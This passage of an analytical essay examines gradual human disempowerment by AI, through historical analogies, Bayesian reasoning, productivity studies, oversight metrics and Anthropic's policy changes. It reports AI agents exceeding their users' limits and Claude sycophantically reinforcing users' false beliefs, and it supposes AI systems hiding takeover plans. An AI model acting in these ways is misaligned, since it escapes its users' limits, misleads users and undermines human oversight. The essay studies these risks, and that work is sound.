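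Events also seem to have borne out part of Grace's account. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites reports that senators from both parties were working on a safety bill mainly because the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI. One person who took a public risk apparently moved them more than 700 agents had. By then, worrying about AI was hardly embarrassing, since the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and 64% of Americans told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast. Yudkowsky's social barrier had largely gone, at least for AI in general, but binding federal rules still hadn't followed, so fear of looking foolish probably wasn't what was holding them up.

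This doesn't prove Soares right. Less than five months passed between the break-in and December, whereas the main international treaty on the ozone layer came eleven years after the 1976 report. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

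### Agents that do as they are told

All of these incidents were warnings about AI systems that acted without permission. But people could also lose influence through systems that do exactly what their owners ask, and a response to the first problem may not help with the second.

Most of the proposals from 2026 would not affect the benefits office. A kill switch lets someone stop a system that misbehaves, but the office's system works well and nobody wants to stop it. Compulsory incident reports don't help if there is no incident. The pre-release reviews in one bill, the American AI Security Act, would check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and software that drafts refusal letters would pass. Hawley summed up his idea of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it", but a careful handover of decisions causes no damage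 that a court could value in money.

A strong response to rogue agents could speed up delegation to AI. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. Once a model does stay within them, customers will have good reason to trust it with more. In November two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, asked the White House for security standards for AI agents and faster deployment of AI-powered defences. Both requests make sense. But if AI attacks arrive faster than people can respond, defenders will hand more of the work to AI, and people will have given up some control in response to a warning about losing it.

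The opposing view, which has some merit, is that frightening events make people more cautious about AI in general. People who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast probably aren't distinguishing rogue agents from excessive delegation, and a pause in development gives society more time to deal with both. Some proposals would also address both problems. Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to make companies disclose any use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it. Companies do this deliberately, so the rule would cover delegation by consent, at least inside AI companies. A kill switch might also help, because an organisation that plans for its AI system being shut off has to find out whether it can do the work without it.

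The Dutch benefits scandal supports this view better than anything from 2026, because it helped bring down a government even though no agent escaped. Delegation by consent can therefore produce a warning that people take very seriously. But it did so in this case because the system's mistakes ruined lives in a way that families could describe and journalists could investigate. People might come to depend just as heavily on a system that made few such mistakes, without ever getting that warning.

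General caution about AI also has to reach the organisations that are handing work over to it. When OpenAI shelves a model, the benefits office still has last year's model, which may be good enough to replace its staff. Comparing how organisations supervised their AI systems before and after the summer of 2026 would help show whether the caution spread. The figures that He and colleagues collected on unreviewed code changes stop in April, three months before the break-in. If the unreviewed share fell at software companies after July, the warning carried over to everyday delegation, but not if the share kept rising while the same companies' executives called for tougher rules on rogue AI.

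## Whether a transition that feels gradual should reassure anyone

Without a warning sign that everyone accepts, people will mostly judge the transition by how it feels. If it feels gradual, they may conclude that it is gradual and therefore safe. There are good arguments that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one, but they depend on how fast AI is actually spreading and whether people can correct their mistakes. The transition could feel normal even if AI were spreading quickly or mistakes were hard to correct.

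### The case for taking comfort

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing weaker systems first and learning from their use. It said a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulation, all "while the stakes are relatively low". Society would also face fewer situations in which it has only one chance to get things right.

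There is a strong argument that gradual change gives society time to adapt. A country that has dealt with pupils using AI to cheat and coding agents making careless mistakes has had some practice before it decides whether an AI system should run its tax office. But the time only helps if people use it, and it may not last. OpenAI expected the change to come "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it began slowly, and thought developers might have to slow down deliberately so that society could adapt.

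OpenAI's later statements express even less confidence in slow reform. *Built for broad benefit* says the world should be able to act together to slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, so that safety and society's resilience can keep up. *Industrial policy for the intelligence age* (2026) says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's expectation that a new social contract will arrive piecemeal.

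Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for calm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from innovation (making products with them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of its use). Invention can be fast while diffusion is slow, because firms may have to reorganise, and norms and laws may have to change. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He says of society's preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

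Economic history gives them some support. American factories could buy electricity from the 1880s, but most gained little from it until the 1920s, when they reorganised their floors around many small motors instead of one big engine. James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, cites this sort of delay in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* as his reason for sympathising with Altman. In June 2025 he also saw no sign of a very fast transition in broad economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

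These arguments depend on AI spreading slowly, or on people correcting mistakes as they appear. A transition can feel gradual without either being true. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system to read scans. One has its radiologists read a tenth of the scans unaided, and the other has let its last radiologists retire. At both, patients get their results quickly and staff find the system unremarkable. If the system failed, the first hospital would struggle, but the second would have to stop reading scans.

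The feeling that change is gradual is also a poor guide to how far AI could soon spread. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". That fits the idea that diffusion is slow, but it also means, like Mowshowitz's point about inattention, that a lot could change quickly once people and firms learn to use what already exists.

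Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the transition feeling gradual. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that slow diffusion supports their claims about jobs but not their claims about misuse, because a criminal can use AI for a cyberattack without first reorganising a company. Their relative calm about misuse rests on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

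Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies and researchers reduced the danger by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. However, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have done far too little to build resilience against AI. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". So the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology think a good outcome depends on work that governments have mostly not done.

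Slow diffusion is also less comforting when the danger itself is slow. It gives a society decades to prepare for an attack, but that is also long enough for a benefits office to make forty small cuts, for its experienced staff to retire, and for new managers to see the result as normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, similarly argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still end up unlike those of any earlier technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they should have been clearer about diffuse risks. They think resilience matters for those risks as well as for catastrophes, and they warn policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction".

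### Two harms that nobody could feel

Societies have corrected some slow harms fairly quickly and left others for generations, though daily life felt equally normal in both cases. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped create an example of each. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. In 1928 he led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe gases for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans.

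In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996, but scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until about the 2060s.

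Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the harm would build up very gradually. He thought that by the time the public and the government noticed, nearly everyone would be using the fuel and many cars would need it. The US government began to cut the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, and banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

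| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Early scientific warning | 1974 | 1925 |
| First serious US limits | 1978 | 1970s |
| Nearly complete end in the US | 1996 | 1996 |
| Years from warning to end | 22 | 71 |

Spray cans and cars worked normally throughout, so how daily life felt can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that scientists had a good baseline for ozone. The British station had measured it since 1957, so the fall stood out. The main expert on lead was Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry paid for. He found lead in nearly everyone he tested, including farm workers in rural Mexico, and concluded that the human body naturally contained some. This was a version of the shifting-baseline mistake. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had taken widespread contamination for a natural level, and that ordinary Americans carried roughly a hundred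 times as much lead as people once had.

It also mattered who controlled the evidence. For about forty years, the companies that profited from leaded petrol paid for most of the research into its safety. CFC manufacturers disputed the ozone theory too, but Molina and Rowland worked at a university and the Antarctic measurements came from a publicly funded programme. As Sotala pointed out, CFCs were fairly easy to replace. A handful of chemical companies made them, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Leaded petrol was harder to replace because engines and refineries had developed around it. American policy changed partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers began fitting in the mid-1970s to reduce smog.

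Leaded petrol even had a warning shot. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing fumes from the additive, and several cities banned the fuel. A government committee spent some months examining garage workers and drivers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended safety rules for people handling the additive. Sales resumed in 1926. The rules dealt with sudden poisoning at work but did nothing about everyone else's slow exposure. Similarly, a kill switch for rogue AI agents would do nothing about ordinary delegation to AI.

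Two cases can't show how often societies correct slow harms, and these two are famous partly because they are so clear. The lead case is also partly encouraging, because the United States corrected its mistake and average lead levels in American children's blood have fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s.

Still, a slow loss of influence looks more like lead pollution than ozone depletion. People's idea of normal shifts as it happens, the companies that benefit hold most of the data, and organisations rebuild themselves around the product. In one respect it would be harder to correct than lead pollution, because it would weaken the institutions that would have to correct it. Patterson had a university to work in, and regulators could still act on what he and others found.

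### If people fight back

People also correct slow harms by protesting, and Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks writers on gradual disempowerment have mostly left this out. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for using only positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, and ignoring negative feedback, in which a change provokes resistance that slows it down. Their scenarios therefore show societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

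Jedlička's view has plenty of historical support. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Protests against AI so far include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, in which the writers demanded rules on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb job losses that would cause serious conflict elsewhere.

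People act on what they believe, whether or not they are right. If enough customers withdraw their money because they think a bank is about to fail, it fails. Jedlička thinks beliefs about AI could have similar effects. He describes a possible "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting superintelligence, which could happen before superintelligence exists. People's reaction might even prevent superintelligence from arriving.

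This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss such restraints and argue that AI would weaken them. They also consider revolt, though Jedlička is right that they do so only briefly and expect AI-run security forces to prevent it. His objection is strongest for the decades before any state has such forces, when millions of people might be losing their jobs but would still have the vote.

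Resistance may stop the process or only delay it, depending on what people are reacting to. Suppose that without resistance, a society would hand over 5% of all its decisions to AI systems each year and finish in twenty years.

If people react to the total they have handed over, their resistance might reverse a tenth of that total each year. With 5 percentage points of new handovers a year, the share handed over would then level off at 50%, because resistance would reverse 5 points a year at that level.

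If people react to the speed of change, their resistance might cancel half a point for every point by which the share rises. The yearly rise *x* then solves

*x* = 5 − 0.5*x*

so *x* is about 3.3 points. The share never levels off, and AI systems end up with every decision after thirty years instead of twenty.

The evidence on shifting baselines suggests that people react more to the speed of change than to the total amount. The Luddites fit this pattern. English workers broke looms when the machines were new and threatening, but had largely stopped by the 1850s, when machines made far more of the country's cloth. However, resistance can also leave lasting rules, such as a licence requirement or a contract clause that keeps a person in charge, and these do limit the total amount of change.

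Jedlička's objection also counts against Altman's prediction that living through the transition will feel "impressive but manageable". If Jedlička is right, there will be strikes, sabotage and bitter elections. Someone who finds him convincing should doubt both that people would lose their influence quietly and that the transition will be quiet at all. Nor can they treat calm as a sign of safety, because Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out without apparent warning.

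Pethokoukis gives some unintended support to the strong claim that the feeling of continuity helps cause people to lose influence. If a backlash would preserve their influence, anything that keeps people calm puts it at risk by making a backlash less likely. He suspects that Altman's essay has this effect, and reads it as a well-timed answer to public anxiety from someone who is "hardly a disinterested observer". If the future feels inevitable rather than threatening, he writes, "resistance dissolves". A prediction of a calm transition could then help keep people calm. But for the strong claim to hold, a backlash would also have to overcome competition between firms and countries.

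### What a calm feeling is evidence of

If the transition has felt smooth so far, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that should change anyone's mind. The updated probability of each possible future is its prior probability times the chance that things would feel smooth by now if that future were on its way, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the futures add up to 1.

| Future | Prior | Chance of a smooth feeling so far | Product | Updated probability |
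|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adaptation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abrupt takeover | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.82, so the updated probability of good adaptation is 0.45 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.55. The probability of abrupt takeover falls from 20% to 12%, because a world heading for a takeover would be more likely to have had frightening incidents by now. A transition that feels gradual is therefore somewhat reassuring about takeover. But good adaptation is still five thirds as likely as gradual disempowerment, and the probability of gradual disempowerment has risen slightly, from 30% to 33%. A calm transition should slightly increase the worry of someone whose main fear is a slow loss of influence.

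More calm years wouldn't help distinguish good adaptation from gradual disempowerment. If each of five calm years counted as separate evidence with the same chances, the probability of abrupt takeover would fall to about 1%, while good adaptation and gradual disempowerment would stand at about 62% and 37%, still in the ratio of 5 to 3. In reality, one calm year makes another more likely, so the years aren't separate evidence and the takeover figure should fall more slowly. If two people disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is, living through the same calm won't bring them closer. Someone who starts with 0.3 for good adaptation and 0.5 for gradual disempowerment ends up with 0.33 and 0.55 after one calm year.

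The result depends on the chances in the middle column of the table, and people could reasonably choose others.

| Assumption | Chance of a smooth feeling (good, gradual, abrupt) | Good adaptation | Gradual disempowerment | Abrupt takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| A takeover gives no early signs | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Losing influence causes unrest | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
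| Adapting well causes unrest | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

If AI systems planning a takeover would hide it well, a transition that feels gradual is no evidence against one. The feeling is reassuring about gradual disempowerment only if people losing their influence would be more restless than people keeping it. That could be true, especially if they were also losing their jobs and incomes. It is much less likely if output is booming and state payments are generous, which is the version of the scenario the argument is mostly about.

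Jedlička's examples don't establish it either, because unrest also accompanied changes that eventually went well. Industrialising Britain gained factory laws, legal trade unions and a much wider vote after decades of strikes, riots and mass petitions. If adapting well usually involves such conflict, the last row of the table is the most realistic. In that row, a quiet transition is a bad sign, and gradual disempowerment becomes the most likely future, at 44%.

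The same reasoning applies to a transition that feels rough. After the break-ins of 2026, many people would deny that the transition has felt smooth. Under the original assumptions, a transition that feels rough would raise the probability of abrupt takeover from 20% to 56% (0.10 ÷ 0.18). That jump seems far too large, since people may be upset about jobs, electricity bills or fake videos even if no AI system is close to taking over. The original assumptions include only a 10% chance that good adaptation would feel rough, which is probably too low. If that chance is 50%, as in the last row, a transition that feels rough raises the probability of good adaptation to 66% and lowers that of gradual disempowerment to 8%.

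A reader can reach almost any conclusion about gradual disempowerment by changing one number that nobody has measured. Settling the question would take evidence that is clearly more common when people are keeping their influence than when they are losing it, and how the transition feels doesn't seem to meet that standard.

### How well people judge their own experience

The calculation assumes people can at least tell how things are going for them personally. There is some evidence that they can't, even over a few hours of familiar work.

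In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) report on a follow-up study. But the developers believed, on average, that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, a gap that Bowley (2026) stresses in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

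In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimates now pointed to a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, although both ranges include no effect. METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only 2. Because the study probably missed the tasks where AI helps most, METR thinks the true gain is likely larger.

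This suggests that the developers' sense of how much AI helps them may have become more accurate. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a 12% gain on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot, compared with 6% overall. So their expectations were informative, even if unreliable about the size of the gain.

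However, the way the experiment broke down should worry anyone who hopes to check such feelings. A trial needs some people to work without AI, and the more people depend on it, the fewer will agree. One developer compared working without AI to crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The same could happen with larger questions. If every ministry uses AI to draft its decisions, there will be no ministry without it to compare them with to see what they have gained or lost.

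Researchers may then have to rely on people's own estimates. In METR's May 2026 survey, the typical respondent estimated that AI had made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which METR suspects is because they know about the gap between felt and measured gains. Altman uses the same kind of evidence in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he reports that scientists have told him AI makes them two or three times more productive. The scientists may be right, but the first trial shows that sincere, experienced people can be far off.

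A developer who misjudges his speed loses time, but *Who's in Charge?* deals with something closer to a loss of influence. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025, to find those that might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Severe cases were rare. *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary, puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

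In most of these conversations, people asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and then accepted the answer without any pressure from Claude. Sometimes Claude kept agreeing with theories about stalkers or conspiracies, and the theories grew more elaborate with each reply.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But it stayed above average when users had apparently taken on false beliefs.

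The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for regret, and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Someone who has come to believe in an imaginary plot doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to complain. If people can also lose influence over society without noticing, their satisfaction won't show whether they have lost it.

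The data have other limits. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Claude classified the conversations, and its judgements were usually close to those of humans. Claude's users may also differ from those of other chatbots. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Users may have become more open about personal problems, or more people with such problems may have started to leave ratings.

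The ratings also matter because developers use people's preferences to train AI systems. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make such answers much more or less common. Following users' ratings might have been worse, but training of this kind still does little to correct the problem.

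Altman makes the same point about social media feeds, which he gives as an example of misaligned AI in the essay that predicts a manageable transition. He writes that their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling because they understand people's short-term preferences and exploit something in the brain that overrides the long-term ones. If he is right, someone can enjoy an evening on a feed and still wish, on reflection, that they spent their evenings differently. He wants developers to build AI that serves what people "really want over the long-term", so he can't treat people's comfort in the moment as evidence that the developers have succeeded.

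None of these studies measured how people feel about society as a whole. Asking millions of people might cancel out some individual mistakes, but not those that most people make in the same direction, as the developers did in the first trial. It is also harder to judge how much influence voters have kept over twenty years than how long one programming task took.

The history of social media feeds shows that people can respond to a mistake of this kind even after many years. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms in December 2025, nearly two decades after Facebook introduced its news feed. Whether or not the ban is a good idea, the country could pass it because its schools, hospitals and ministries can run without social media, but after two decades of delegating work to AI, they may not be able to run without it.

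## What to measure instead of the feeling

Scientists could tell that the ozone layer was thinning because their measurements began long before anyone suspected a problem. Nobody has a comparable record of human influence. Moon and Boudreaux, who propose counting decisive coalitions, write that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of that influence. Researchers have proposed many metrics, though, and have collected a few figures more than once.

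### What people have proposed counting

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of the systems they study. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is still created by people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

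Almost none of these measures has historical data. The main exception is workers' share of US GDP, which has been stable for over a century on the measure Kulveit and colleagues use. A narrower official measure, covering only nonfarm businesses, has dropped by several percentage points since 2000, mostly before modern AI, so a fall wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. Workers' share may also fall too late to give warning. In the worked example based on Korinek and Suh's model, it was still above 90% shortly before wages peaked and collapsed.

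The other indicators are harder to interpret or collect. When an AI system takes over a clerk's job, national accounts mostly record the saving as company profit, so capital's share includes the AI system's contribution but doesn't show it separately. Legislation is easy to count, but laws were getting longer long before politicians could use AI to draft them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. They also leave open where the tipping points are and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

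Moon and Boudreaux focus on who makes decisions. They want researchers to develop "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions or shapes the options people see. For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, they want policymakers to consider a minimum level of human participation. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. In a June 2026 interview with RAND, Boudreaux named three trends to watch: how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the system's authority is. He said he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" for governments and companies.

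*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest thing so far to an evaluation of human agency. It graded AI assistants on behaviors such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user, and found low to moderate support for users' agency. But it doesn't account for how people use the assistant, so an assistant would get the same score whether a ministry used it to correct spelling or to write the budget.

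By late 2026, the repeated measurements closest to Boudreaux's trends came from software development.

| What researchers measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes that a person reviewed, at one software company | 89% before its AI push | 68% by April 2026 |
| Times per session that Anthropic's staff stepped in while using Claude Code | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

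*Who's in Charge?* found that the share of rated Claude conversations that could disempower the user also rose over about a year, but couldn't establish why. These series are short, come from a handful of companies, and don't cover courts, ministries or armies. A fall in the number of times people step in could be good news.

A falling override rate, like a falling number of errors found, could mean that the system has improved or that staff are checking it less carefully. A caseworker who spends less time on each claim may likewise be careless or have better tools. To interpret either trend, someone has to test the staff directly, for example by planting errors for them to find.

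### Three rules for a slow trend

Even a good indicator is of little use if people compare each year's figure only with the previous year's, as they do with their own experience. The baseline then shifts every year, so a 6% fall looks the same in the tenth year as in the first. Comparing every reading with a fixed starting point, preferably one from before the AI system arrived, avoids this problem.

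Comparison with a fixed point still leaves people arguing about how far is too far because, like Alice with her dial, they will find that no step looks much worse than the one before. A threshold is a measurable limit, set in advance, that triggers a stated action when the indicator crosses it. It turns a slow trend into a yes-or-no event, and people judged a steady trend to have had more impact when they saw it as a record of whether a lake froze. The exact number will be somewhat arbitrary, but people can choose it before they get used to the decline.

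The rule should also name the person who must act. In the smoke experiment, people usually responded when they were alone but waited for each other when they were in groups. NASA did have a constraint on launches after the O-ring damage, but the managers who wanted to launch could waive it. So the rule shouldn't give the duty to act to someone who would prefer that the indicator hadn't crossed the threshold.

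### An agency that measures

Imagine a national benefits agency in which an AI system recommends a decision on each claim and a caseworker signs it. Before introducing the system, the agency chooses four indicators. It plants wrong recommendations among the claims and records the share that caseworkers overrule. It records the median time caseworkers spend on a claim, and how many of its 60 claim types the AI system handles. Once a year, it tests how many of its 100 senior caseworkers can still decide difficult claims correctly without AI.

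The last of these is the agency's version of Moon and Boudreaux's test of whether people could take decisions back. It may be the most important of the four because, for Sienicki and Sienicki, assessing gradual disempowerment means asking whether people can keep or restore meaningful influence.

| Year | Planted errors overruled | Minutes per claim | Claim types AI handles | Caseworkers able to decide without AI |
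|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20.0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 | 75% | 18.4 | 32 | 93 |
| 2 | 71% | 16.9 | 34 | 86 |
| 3 | 66% | 15.6 | 36 | 80 |
| 4 | 62% | 14.3 | 38 | 75 |
| 5 | **59%** | 13.2 | 40 | 70 |
| 6 | 55% | 12.1 | 42 | 65 |
| 7 | 52% | **11.2** | 44 | 60 |
| 8 | 49% | 10.3 | **46** | **56** |
| Threshold | below 60% | below 12 | above 45 | below 60 |

The bold figures are the first in each column to cross the threshold. In the fifth year, caseworkers overrule 59% of planted errors, so an inspector outside the agency must stop the agency from giving the AI system new types of claim until the figure is back above 70%. The agency might raise it by retraining its staff or giving them fewer claims each.

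Suppose the agency instead held a review whenever any indicator got worse by more than 10% in a year. It would hold no reviews, because the largest change in any year is about 8%. Managers would see four small declines every year for eight years. By the fifth year, the share of planted errors that staff overrule has fallen by a quarter, and they spend a third less time on each claim.

A stricter yearly rule wouldn't solve this. If a 5% change triggered a review, the agency would hold one every year, starting in the first year, when little had gone wrong, and managers would probably come to treat it as a formality.

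The starting point matters as much as the threshold. The limit of 60% is three quarters of the starting value. If the agency had begun measuring only in the fourth year, it would have started from 62% and set the limit at about 46%. At the same rate of decline, caseworkers would cross that limit in the ninth year instead of the fifth. Many organisations already use AI heavily and have no measurements from before, so their starting points may include a good deal of decline, much as Kehoe's "natural" lead levels included pollution.

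Crossing the limit doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. If the AI system now makes a tenth as many mistakes, catching 59% of them may protect claimants better than catching 80% did at the start. This is why the limit triggers a freeze and not a shutdown. The agency may well decide that the lower catch rate is acceptable, but it has to make that decision openly and for the whole decline at once.

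### A signature on every claim

If the agency had used human sign-off as its indicator, the figure would have been 100% in all eight years, because a caseworker signs every claim. This is the main danger in requiring a minimum level of human participation, since people's presence is the easiest part of oversight to count and to keep. In the experiment on supervising a simulated agent, people approved nearly all of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

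A count of the people in a chain of command would be the same whether or not the officer on duty was willing to disobey. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to notify his superiors, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* retells this story and asks whether military AI systems could allow that kind of disobedience.

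Planted errors test whether people will say no, but they would be harder to use in a warning centre than in a benefits agency, because a convincing false report of missiles is dangerous.

### Meeting the number

Staff can also meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. A caseworker could leave a finished claim open to increase the minutes recorded. If the planted errors always involve a wrong date of birth, staff will learn to check dates of birth. The agency could even improve its yearly test results by coaching people for the test, while they forget how to handle what it doesn't cover.

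This often happens without bad faith. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in 2026, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording but not its purpose. He also worries that the company's earlier focus on a few security measures against model theft led it to neglect many duller improvements.

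The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a smaller example. The original policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. As far as an outsider can tell, that was a sensible correction. But Anthropic was also loosening a rule it found inconvenient, and it can be hard to tell whether a change like this is a correction or a convenience.

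Some defences are fairly easy to set up. The agency could keep changing the kinds of errors it plants, have an outside body plant them, and keep a few measures without targets. The more an indicator can hurt the people it measures, the more effort they will put into making the number look good, so these defences would have to improve as the stakes rise.

### When the threshold gets close

Anthropic is the best-documented case of an organisation rewriting its own thresholds. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic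 committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

These thresholds were for AI capabilities, unlike the benefits agency's, which are for what people can still do. But the policy had much of what the design rules require, including stated limits and actions, and a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

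Anthropic changed the policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to act and copy itself autonomously would trigger more testing but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level's security measures to withstand sophisticated insiders. It published a reason for each change. It also tightened some rules, and in 2024 it added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research.

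By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. The new version had a single, much higher threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

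Anthropic also dropped the pause commitment. It now promises to delay development as needed in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, though it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, but Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

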